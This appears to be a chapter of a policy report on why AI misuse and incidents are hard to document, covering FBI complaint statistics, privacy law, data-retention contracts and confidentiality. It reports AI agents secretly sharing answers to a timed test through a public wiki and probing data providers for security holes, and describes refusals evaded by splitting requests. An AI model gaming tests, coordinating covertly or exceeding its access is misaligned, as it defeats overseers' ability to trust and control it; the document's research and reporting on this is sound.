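The researchers also expect that they missed many incidents, partly because confidentiality may prevent professional programmers from sharing transcripts. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a bank's customer records. The programmer at the bank has the full transcript, but her employment contract forbids her to post it, while a student whose agent deletes his essay is free to post his. The public record therefore probably contains too many hobbyists and students, and too few of the companies where an AI agent can do the most damage.

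Misuse is harder to document from outside than accidents are, because the person with the transcript is usually the offender. A scammer, unlike a user whose files an AI system has deleted, has no reason to publish the chat in which it wrote his messages. Researchers can collect scam messages from recipients, but those messages seldom show which AI system wrote them, or whether one did.

AI agents also leave traces on the websites they visit. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that researchers had found thousands of what they believed were OpenAI's agents using a German wiki as a message board to share answers to a timed test. Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. They dated the first attempt to 11 May and the first success to 24 May, according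 to the technology site tbreak (2026).

Other people could build on this work immediately because the traces were public. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search for similar traces elsewhere. Within a few hours he was sharing sites that the original report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

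Transluce, an independent research laboratory, then used records from urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses, to move the earliest known date back by about two months. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI incidents by two criminologists, cites Transluce's finding that agents were probing public data providers for security holes as early as March, after ordinary attempts to retrieve data had failed. This too was an unintended model action. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the record of such incidents contains only what someone noticed and disclosed, and argue that a proper reporting system would also count the cases in which the controls worked.

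The same approach can find misuse when the offender has to act in public, as advertisers do. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found that 63 scam advertisers had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 deepfake political adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts used fake videos of people such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders to offer older people government benefits that didn't exist, according to the Revolving Door Project, a US watchdog. These numbers are unusually solid for AI misuse, but they don't show how many people lost money or which company's AI made the videos.

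Hackers try harder to stay hidden, but outsiders sometimes detect them too. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe an intrusion into Mexican government bodies and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers had used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so neither developer could have seen the whole attack in its own logs.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat from attacks that use AI models, and propose using honeypots, which are decoy computer systems that exist only to attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypots work regardless of whose model the attacker uses, including models that attackers run on their own machines, where no developer or cloud host can see them. However, honeypots can't easily identify the person behind an attack, and they will miss attackers who choose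 their victims individually.

### Complaints from victims

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. The FBI labeled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). It adds this label to complaints it has already classified by type of crime, such as investment fraud or extortion.

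This was the first year in which the FBI counted cases involving AI, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. In a statement quoted by the website Shadow AI Watch, the FBI said that it identifies these cases from "the complainants' statements and keywords they may use", and that the true number could be higher.

The true figure could be much higher. The nurse in the furniture-shop case had no reason to mention AI, so her complaint would not have received the label. A victim is more likely to suspect AI after a phone call in a relative's cloned voice or a video of a celebrity who later denies making it. The label therefore probably covers deepfakes much better than text, even though chatbots mostly produce text.

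Keyword searches can also overcount AI fraud. A fake investment site that promises profits from an "AI trading bot" may involve no AI, but the victim will probably use the word when describing it. This matters because investment scams account for $632 million, or about 71%, of all AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They account for only 41% of losses across all complaints.

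The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Much of the gap may come from the mix of crimes, since investment scams take far more money per victim than most other crimes. People who have lost their savings may also write longer complaints, which gives them more chances to mention AI. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as profitable.

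Some comparisons within the data are safer. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, or 39%. People aged 60 and over accounted for about 37% of losses across all complaints. The FBI's figures therefore give little support to the idea that older people bear a much larger share of losses from AI scams than from other online crime.

The FBI's figures include only what victims report, and some companies hit by ransomware report no loss figure. Next year's AI count will also be hard to interpret. If it doubles, there might be more AI fraud, or more victims might recognise voice cloning because they have read about it. The FBI could reduce this problem by asking every complainant the same question about AI, though victims who received only text would still have to guess.

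### Agreement and conflict with the developers' accounts

Outside evidence and the developers' own reports agree fairly well on how misuse happens. GAO's testers got past refusals, as did the Iranian malware builder Anthropic described, who split his work into innocent-looking pieces. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. OpenAI found mentions of debts, fines and apparent detention in the chats of the Cambodian network it banned. This agreement is strong evidence because the FBI and OpenAI used independent sources, with the FBI hearing from victims and OpenAI reading the offenders' own conversations.

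The AI label may capture little of this fraud. If scam centres routinely use chatbots to translate and write their messages, like the network OpenAI described, then AI played a part in far more than the $632 million of investment losses that carry the label. Nobody can currently calculate the real figure, because OpenAI doesn't know how much money that network took and the FBI doesn't know which of its complainants were talking to a chatbot user.

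The sources differ most on which kinds of misuse are common. Fraud accounts for 85% of the losses in the FBI's data but only one of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, while ten of that report's cases involve surveillance. Anthropic had warned that its cases were not typical. The FBI's data are no more complete, because they depend on complaints from victims. When a laboratory uses Claude to make a virus more dangerous, there is no victim to file a complaint, and people under surveillance by their own government seldom know about it. For these kinds of misuse, the developers' reports may be the only public evidence.

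In the German wiki case, outsiders contradicted the impression left by OpenAI's silence. Customer contracts and users' privacy can't easily explain that silence, since the agents were apparently OpenAI's own and the website was open to anyone. OpenAI may have wanted to finish investigating first, or it may have preferred not to announce the problem.

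## What privacy law lets a developer say about a user

Most misuse, unlike the German wiki case, involves a customer, and the law limits what a developer may publish about that person. American and European law both restrict the publication of names and conversation text, though in quite different ways. Neither does much to stop a developer from publishing totals, its counting methods, or the denominators that threat reports usually lack.

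### Messages and account records in American law

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop service providers from handing over people's stored messages. According to Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, Congress last amended section 2702, the Act's rule on voluntary disclosure, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

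Section 2702, which the legal site FindLaw reproduces in full, protects messages much more strongly than account records. A provider that serves the public may not knowingly divulge the contents of a stored message to "any person or entity". It may voluntarily give account records, such as a subscriber's name or login times, to anyone except a government body. On a plain reading, a developer could tell a newspaper who runs the furniture-shop fraud but could not tell the police, and it could not show the prompts to either. The section has no rule for a published report, which reaches both.

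None of the exceptions that let a provider disclose messages covers research or informing the public. A provider may disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. The nurse's €8,000 wouldn't qualify. A provider may also give police messages that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime, but a developer that scans conversations for fraud would struggle to claim that it found fraud inadvertently.

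Another exception allows disclosures that are "necessarily incident" to protecting the provider's rights or property. It fits a developer's warning to a competitor about fraudulent accounts being used to attack them both, and it might also cover a public report on distillation, where the developer is the victim. It is a poor fit for a report on a romance scam, because the scam threatens somebody else's savings. If developers rely on this exception, they can more easily describe attacks on themselves than attacks on the public.

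A strict reading of the Act would prohibit much of what developers already publish. The law defines contents as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which could include a paraphrase of a prompt. Section 2702 also has no exemption for messages with the names removed. Yet paraphrased prompts appear in nearly every threat report. Developers may be relying on users' consent, which the Act accepts and which they could write into their terms of service. They could also argue that they are the recipients of users' prompts and can therefore consent to disclosing them. Or they may believe that the Act doesn't apply to them.

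### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act covers services that let people send and receive electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that AI companies fall into at least one of these categories and that both prompts and answers count as contents. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though the other party is a computer. They have also treated search queries as contents, and prompts are very similar.

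The US government seems to agree. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the Act when applying for a warrant to get a user's data from OpenAI. Pfefferkorn admits this is weak evidence, since the agent may have copied the wording from an older application about e-mail.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) also predicts that courts will apply the Act to chatbots, but notes that no reported decision has directly addressed the question. Specialists on a conference panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought the Act probably covered many chatbots, but conceded that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

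A California appeal court has given developers an argument that the Act does not apply to them. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), it held that the Act does not protect messages held by Snap and Meta, which use their customers' data for their own business purposes, because the companies' ability to access and use that data "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". The digital-rights group EFF has urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that people expect privacy from these companies even though they can read what they store.

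If other courts adopt the *Snap* reasoning, a developer that trains its models on customers' chats, or reads them to enforce its rules, would be free under the Act to publish those chats. The Act would still bind a developer that had promised a business customer never to look at its data. The monitoring that uncovers misuse would therefore remove the Act's barrier to describing it, though the developer's own privacy policy might still forbid publication.

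Until a higher court settles the matter, a cautious lawyer will probably advise a developer to assume the Act applies. The resulting silence is partly a choice, because the developer is avoiding a legal risk rather than obeying a clear prohibition.

### Child sexual abuse material

American law is much stricter about images of child sexual abuse. 18 U.S.C. 2258A requires providers to report them to NCMEC, and the Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports. Section 2258A does not require providers to search for the material, so a company that scans everything will report far more than one that waits for complaints. The statute also leaves most of the details in a report to the provider's discretion, and it did not require Amazon to tell NCMEC where its material came from.

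Outsiders can't check these reports, because possessing the images is a crime. The main federal offence, 18 U.S.C. 2252A, has no exemption for research. It offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, which might help a person who stumbles on an image but doesn't help someone building a dataset. The offence also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child.

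These rules also hinder safety testing. Suppose a university team wants to know how often an image generator produces child sexual abuse material when asked. Every successful test would create an illegal image, so the team can't run the experiment. The team can check whether the generator makes both sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, and infer that the generator could probably combine them. That gives some evidence of the model's abilities but doesn't measure how often its safeguards fail.

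Developers should not publish images of child sexual abuse, but the law lets them publish almost everything else. Section 2258A would not have prevented OpenAI from publishing separate figures for uploads of existing images and attempts to generate new ones. The public would have learned much more from those figures about how people misuse its models.

### Naming an offender under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It generally treats prompts and account records alike, since both relate to a person. Companies and government agencies are not natural persons, so the GDPR seldom prevents a developer from naming an organisation. Its limited geographical scope includes people in the EU who use a service offered there, and anything a company does with personal data in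 the course of its European business. An American developer that publishes a report about a consultant in Mali may well fall outside it.

A developer needs a legal basis to publish personal data, and the most plausible one is usually "legitimate interests" under Article 6. This basis has three conditions. The developer must have a legitimate purpose, such as warning people about a fraud. Publishing the data must be necessary for that purpose, and publishing a name usually isn't, because people can learn to recognise a refund scam without knowing who invented it. The offender's interests and rights must not override the developer's purpose. A developer that gets this wrong can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

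A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using some kinds of data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal such things as a person's political opinions, religion, health or sex life, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. This matters for reports on influence operations, because the chats contain a lot of political content. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, so a developer can more easily quote a propagandist's public posts than the chat in which he drafted them.

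Article 10 of the GDPR is the biggest obstacle to naming offenders. It allows the use of personal data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A developer would need such a law to call a named Belgian a fraudster. It is unclear from Article 10 whether a company's own suspicion, before any charge, counts as data about an offence, but few companies would want to test that in court. Article 85 requires member states to make exemptions for journalism, so a reporter may be able to publish a name that a developer cannot.

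### When an unnamed person is still identifiable

A report can fall under the GDPR even if it doesn't name the person. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, published a press release about a "promising young scientist" in Greece whom it accused of misusing a research grant. It didn't name her, but it gave her gender, her nationality, the funding agency and the approximate size of the grant (€1.1 million), and it said that her father worked at her university. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter.

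She sued and won on appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* that the press release contained personal data. The funding agency's website listed only about 70 projects hosted in Greece, so a reader could find her without disproportionate effort. The court added that news of fraud makes people curious, especially journalists. She had to prove only that readers could reasonably identify her, not that any had done so.

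In October 2025 a lower EU court awarded her €50,000. Wahl (2025), in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*, reports that the judges considered every identifying detail unnecessary except the size of the grant. Greek courts had by then cleared her of everything OLAF alleged. Both EU rulings applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court of Justice interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

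Threat reports often contain details that could identify someone they don't name. "A consultant in Bamako who builds surveillance systems for the state" could describe very few people. A similar description of someone in Brussels would probably be personal data under the GDPR, even without a name. This makes Anthropic's decision not to name the institutions in its biology cases look more reasonable. The GDPR does not protect universities themselves, but naming the university and the virus might identify the one person there who works on it.

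The court was more permissive about data that stay within a closed group. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU body that had handled the failure asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to identify the writers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that such data are not personal data for every recipient in every case. A comment might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could not realistically find out who had written it. It was still personal data for the EU body, which should have told people in advance that it would share their comments.

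By the same reasoning, if a developer removed names from its misuse records and gave the records to a university team that could not trace anyone, the GDPR might not apply to the team. It would still apply to the developer, which would have to tell users about such sharing when it collected their data. The ruling helps less with publication, because a public report reaches the offender's colleagues, neighbours and former partners, some of whom will recognise him.

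### One case published in three ways

Suppose that a member of the furniture-shop ring lives in Ghent and also has an account with the developer in his own name. (When the ring works through the deployer's assistant, the developer usually handles the data on the deployer's behalf under Article 28 of the GDPR, and has even less freedom.) He generates 3,000 fraudulent refund messages before the developer bans him. The developer could publish any of three versions:

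- **With his name:** his full name, his home town and four of his prompts.
- **With a pseudonym:** an account of how "Actor 17" worked, with the web address of his fake shop and the network address from which he logged in.
- **As a count:** a statement that the developer investigated 9,000 of its 40 million accounts in three months and banned 412 of them for refund fraud.

| Version | Stored Communications Act, if it applies | GDPR | What the public loses |
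|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Allows the name, at least to private recipients; bars the prompts without consent | Probably unlawful unless a national law authorises it | Any idea of how common the fraud is |
| Pseudonym | Allows the login address; doubtful for anything taken from prompts | Still personal data, but easier to justify | The means to trace him in court records or other companies' reports |
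| Count | Allows it | Anonymous, so outside the GDPR | The method, the harm and any way to check an individual case |

The pseudonymous version depends heavily on where each technical trace came from. If the man typed his fake shop's address into a prompt, the address is arguably part of a message, which the Stored Communications Act would protect. The Act would not apply if the developer found the same address by searching the web. Under the GDPR, the source matters less than the purpose. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so a developer has a good case for sharing the address with banks and browser makers that can block it, though Article 10 might still be an obstacle.

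The pseudonym protects the man but makes the evidence somewhat less useful. A security team can search its records for the web address and confirm that the shop existed. But if a court in Ghent convicts him a year later, nobody outside the developer can connect the conviction to Actor 17. And if another developer describes him as "Group B", a researcher will count him twice.

Only the count gives a rate, about 10 banned accounts per million. But it doesn't distinguish a man who sent thousands of messages from a student who tried once, and the public has to trust how the developer sorted the accounts. Publishing the count together with the pseudonymous story removes most of these losses. The public still couldn't check the story with the man himself, but the OLAF case shows why the law accepts that loss. The scientist OLAF accused turned out to be innocent, and a developer that judges people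 by their chats will sometimes be wrong too.

Privacy law therefore explains only some of the gaps in the developers' reports. It can explain why OpenAI doesn't print a scammer's conversations, but not why OpenAI seldom says how many accounts it banned in a case, or why Anthropic didn't say how many of the biology efforts it found were worrying. A European developer needs a legal basis to compile such totals, because that involves processing personal data, but the GDPR has looser rules for statistics and doesn't apply to truly anonymous results. OpenAI has even published a statistic as sensitive as the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning.

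### Rare cases and small numbers

The main argument against this conclusion is that totals can identify people when developers break them down too finely. Suppose Anthropic sorted its 832 banned hacking accounts by 10 types of activity, 50 countries and 12 months. If the accounts were distributed at random among the 6,000 possible combinations, about 87% of them would be alone in theirs. A colleague who knows that someone in the Luxembourg office lost his account in March could then learn what he had been doing, even though the table contains no names. If Anthropic left out countries and grouped the months into quarters, each combination would contain about 21 accounts on average.

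Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues discuss this trade-off in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. They recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. They also warn that outsiders could manipulate a reporting system to expose a confidential case. For example, if a system publishes a category only once it has five reports, a company could file four fake ones. If the category then appears, the company knows that somebody else, perhaps a competitor, has filed a real report. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover information hidden by pseudonyms or aggregation.

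These are good reasons to publish rare cases with less detail, or to give the detail only to people who have agreed to protect it, but not to withhold large totals. Nobody could identify the man in Ghent from totals of 412 bans, 9,000 investigations or 40 million accounts. A developer could also explain how it chose which accounts to investigate without revealing anything about a user, although it might leave out details that would help offenders avoid detection.

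Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying a report's detail according to whether it is for the public, for reproducing an incident or for a court case. A US federal court imposed something similar on OpenAI in January 2026, when it upheld an order to give a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations and other plaintiffs in a copyright case. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the court required it to hand over the whole sample. The judges found that users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the data.

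A random sample of that size, with similar safeguards, would be very useful for estimating how common AI-assisted fraud is. The plaintiffs, however, have their sample to find out how ChatGPT used their articles. If they come across a refund scam in it, the protective order will probably stop them from telling anyone outside the case.

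## What customer contracts keep out of a developer's view

Privacy law limits what a developer may publish from its records, but a contract with a business customer can leave the developer with no records at all. This affects business traffic most, because people with personal chatbot accounts can seldom negotiate how long the developer keeps their conversations.

### How a contract removes evidence

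When the software firm in the furniture-shop case bought access to the model, it accepted several terms that can keep the developer from seeing the ring.

If the firm bought the model through a cloud host, the prompts may never reach the developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service and lets customers choose how much data it stores. AWS's *Data retention* states that under the setting "none", AWS neither writes prompts and answers to durable storage nor shares them with the model's developer. The firm would be billed for the ring's messages, but the developer couldn't read them.

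If the firm bought access directly, the contract determines how long the developer keeps the prompts and answers. Under zero data retention, the developer discards them once the model has answered. Automatic filters still check each request as it arrives, so the developer can block an openly criminal one, but it can't review earlier requests. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automatic monitoring: fast filters that run while the model is in use, slower checks on whatever those filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs, which can find problems that the fast filters miss. A developer that stores no logs can't carry out those periodic reviews.

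Keeping logs can make fraud much easier to detect. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the assistant handles a million messages a day, and 1% of the honest ones ask a customer for bank details to pay a refund. The ring sends 100 messages a day, all asking for bank details. A filter that flags every such message will flag about 10,000 honest ones and 100 fraudulent ones a day, so 99% of its alarms are false. With 30 days of logs, the developer could instead group messages by sender and see that the ring's account had sent 3,000, all asking for bank details, which no honest shop would do. This works only if the software firm labels each message with the account it came from.

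European law also limits what the developer may do with the data it does keep. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts "only on documented instructions from the controller", unless EU or national law requires otherwise. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses. The developer is usually the software firm's processor, or a sub-processor if the firm is itself processing data for the shops.

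The firm asked the developer to draft and translate messages, so publishing a case study of the firm's users falls outside those instructions. If the developer uses the data for its own purposes, Article 28 treats it as a controller, and it needs its own legal basis for whatever it publishes. Contracts can also instruct the developer to look for abuse or make it a controller for safety monitoring, and they could permit it to publish anonymous totals. Developers usually write the standard terms, so a developer that lacks permission to publish totals may never have asked for it.

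Most business contracts also contain a confidentiality clause, and military customers add their own secrecy rules. The clause typically covers the customer's data, with exceptions for information that is already public, legal orders and anything the customer agrees to release. Terms about abuse usually let the developer investigate and suspend an account, but they don't give it permission to publish what it finds. A developer that caught the ring might therefore be free to ban it and warn the software firm, but not to tell anyone else whose assistant the ring had used.

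### Whether developers still offer zero retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos series. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The change applied even to customers who had already negotiated zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that using the new models voided those agreements for that traffic, with no way to opt out. On Bedrock, AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 from customers who had not agreed to share data with Anthropic.

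Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The company also foresaw real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same rule.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes Anthropic's change to pushback from businesses that couldn't use the models with sensitive information.

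As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still rules out zero retention for Fable and Mythos by default. However, eligible customers can have it with the Fable models for their own internal applications until they move to the new safeguards, and some products built on Claude can pass the option on to their business customers. Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. Customers keep their existing terms for older Claude models.

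| Service | What the provider stores | Who can read it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable and Mythos, standard terms | Prompts and answers, for 30 days | Automatic systems; a few approved staff, mainly after an automatic flag, with every access logged | Longer storage for a safety investigation or a legal duty |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | No copy once the data are in the customer's own cloud storage | Automatic systems and the customer's staff | Alerts about suspected misuse go to the customer |
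| OpenAI: zero data retention | No prompts or answers | Automatic systems and the customer's staff | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, for manual review and reporting |
| Amazon Bedrock: "none" setting | No prompts or answers | Nobody at AWS or the developer | AWS blocks models that require storage |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, hosting Fable | Prompts and answers, for 30 days; Google's copies stay in Google Cloud | Automatic systems by default | As under Anthropic's standard terms |

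The last row covers Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds. Microsoft's 2025 terms for the OpenAI models it sells let it store prompts for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though approved customers could opt out. Google's terms for its own Gemini models on Google Cloud let it log prompts that its filters flagged as suspicious. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations set how long it keeps their business data, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

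### Who receives the alerts

The two new monitoring systems could catch a lot of misuse that zero retention used to hide. Whether the public hears about any of it depends partly on who receives the alerts.

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. It doesn't see the prompts unless the customer shares them, perhaps to appeal a ban. OpenAI could therefore publish how many serious alerts of each type its business customers generated, but it could rarely write a case report about an individual alert.

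Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer. Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*), and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud host can review the conversations behind it. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the host runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its environment, so Anthropic may not have the figures for even a simple count. If so, its future threat reports will draw mostly on people who use Claude through other channels, and readers could wrongly conclude that cloud customers rarely misuse Claude.

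Suppose an engineer at a bank uses Claude to break into a supplier's network. The system detects a pattern over three days and sends the bank a Safety Case, which the bank has to review because customers now staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The bank's security team reads the logs, and the bank dismisses the engineer and apologises to the supplier. The misuse has been dealt with, but researchers have no way to find out that it happened, because the bank has little reason to publicise it and Anthropic might not know about it.

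The arrangement works less well if the customer is the offender, because alerts then go to the people they are about. Real-time filters still apply to such a customer, and companies have to qualify for these terms, which should keep out most criminals. But the life-science platform in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that people a developer would never approve can get access through someone it did approve.

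### What the September 2026 report adds

The platform's zero-retention service hid much of what the researchers asked. But the platform's builders used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that the service didn't cover, so Anthropic had records of what they were building. If the builders had been more careful, the report might have contained four biology cases instead of five.

The filter that set off the investigation works with or without retention. But the request it blocked had not come through the platform as usual, so Anthropic could read the grant application behind it, including the name of the military institute where the work was to take place. If the request had come through the platform normally, the filter might have blocked it without leaving investigators any text to read.

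Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic concludes from these cases that safe access to advanced biology requires checks on who the user is and "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention to identify misuse".

This is good evidence that zero retention can hide serious activity, though a single platform can't show how often it does. Anthropic has some credibility on the point because it was losing customers over retention, but it also had a reason to defend an unpopular policy. Its later decision to let customers hold the logs suggests that detection requires someone, not necessarily the developer, to keep the data, and automatic systems that can search it. Publishing a case also requires a person who understands what happened and is free to describe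 it.

A similar problem arises when access is stolen from innocent customers. The September report describes a French-speaking hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Activity on a stolen key looks to Anthropic, at first, like the work of the key's owner. If the owner has zero retention, the thief's activity isn't retained either. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives such thefts as one reason for monitoring traffic over time. This is probably the most persuasive argument for a company's own security team, since the company is one of the victims.

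Longer retention would not give developers a complete view either. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that capable attackers may choose other providers or models they can run themselves. A strict retention rule at one company could encourage them to do so. Anthropic might then record less misuse without any fall in the total.

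### The customers' case for storing less

Businesses have good reasons to keep their prompts away from developers. A manufacturer that asks a model to improve an unpatented process is handing over a trade secret. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and may endanger legal privilege if an outsider reads a client's documents. Banks hold information that could move share prices. Anthropic says it discussed its new safeguards with more than 100 customers, and with every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Many of them must follow rules about who may see certain material, including privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should check the alerts but wanted this done by their own staff, who already had the training and clearance.

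A company that gives its data to another supplier may also have to notify all its customers and update its contracts with them, which is a lot of work for a large bank.

Thieves can also steal stored data, and courts can order a company to produce it. The plaintiffs in the copyright case against OpenAI could obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations only because OpenAI had kept them. Moving the logs to the customer's own cloud storage reduces this risk, because the customer then controls the encryption keys and can fight a demand for its own records. A thief or a court can still pursue the customer instead.

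These arguments justify keeping most business prompts out of developers' hands, but they don't justify secrecy about how much misuse the monitoring finds. A law firm's clients would lose nothing if the public learned that a developer's systems raised 4,000 alerts across 900 customers and that the customers confirmed 300 of them as misuse. Counting the confirmed cases would require customers to tell somebody what their reviews found, and a company that has just caught its own employee misusing the system may be reluctant to do so, even anonymously.

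### Contracts with evaluators and staff

Two disputes in late 2026, though not about misuse, show how confidentiality also binds people with access to a developer's internal information. Both involved METR, an independent organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check the best reasons for METR's conclusion.

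Anthropic's concern may well be genuine, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help a competitor. Redactions also don't always matter this much. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". When METR assessed one of Anthropic's own risk reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it could consider five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

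An evaluator that reports how much the redactions matter helps readers decide how far to trust the published part. Nobody does this for threat reports. An outside organisation could read a developer's full misuse files under a confidentiality agreement and then state publicly whether the published cases represent them fairly, without naming any user or customer. Under zero retention, however, it would find the same gaps in the files as the developer's own investigators.

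Employees know more than evaluators but usually have less freedom to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

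The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because OpenAI regards the information at the centre of the dispute as confidential. An employee who knows of an unpublished misuse case must likewise judge what the company's policies allow, and may well decide it is safer to say nothing.

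## What government classification withholds

Classification affects far fewer people in the AI industry than customer contracts do, but it covers some of the gravest subjects, including nuclear weapons, foreign spies and the use of AI in war. People who reveal government secrets can go to prison, a harsher penalty than the job loss employees risk when they break a company's confidentiality rules.

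### How secrecy rules bind a company

Authorized American officials may classify information if they judge that its release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, sets three levels based on the harm that release could cause: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone has produced for it. Officials may not classify something merely to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether they have.

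A developer's own records therefore don't become secret just because a foreign spy wrote some of the prompts. A company comes under the rules mainly by agreeing to them. It obtains a security clearance and signs a contract that specifies what is secret and how to protect it. Employees who need access pass a background check and sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life. (A national security letter, with which the FBI can demand customer records and usually forbid the company to mention it, needs no such agreement.)

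Suppose an intelligence agency tells cleared employees of a developer that certain accounts belong to a foreign spy service, and the developer finds in its logs that the users were writing phishing e-mails. The developer may publish the e-mails, subject to privacy law, because they come from its own records, but it may not disclose the classified tip that makes it so sure who wrote them.

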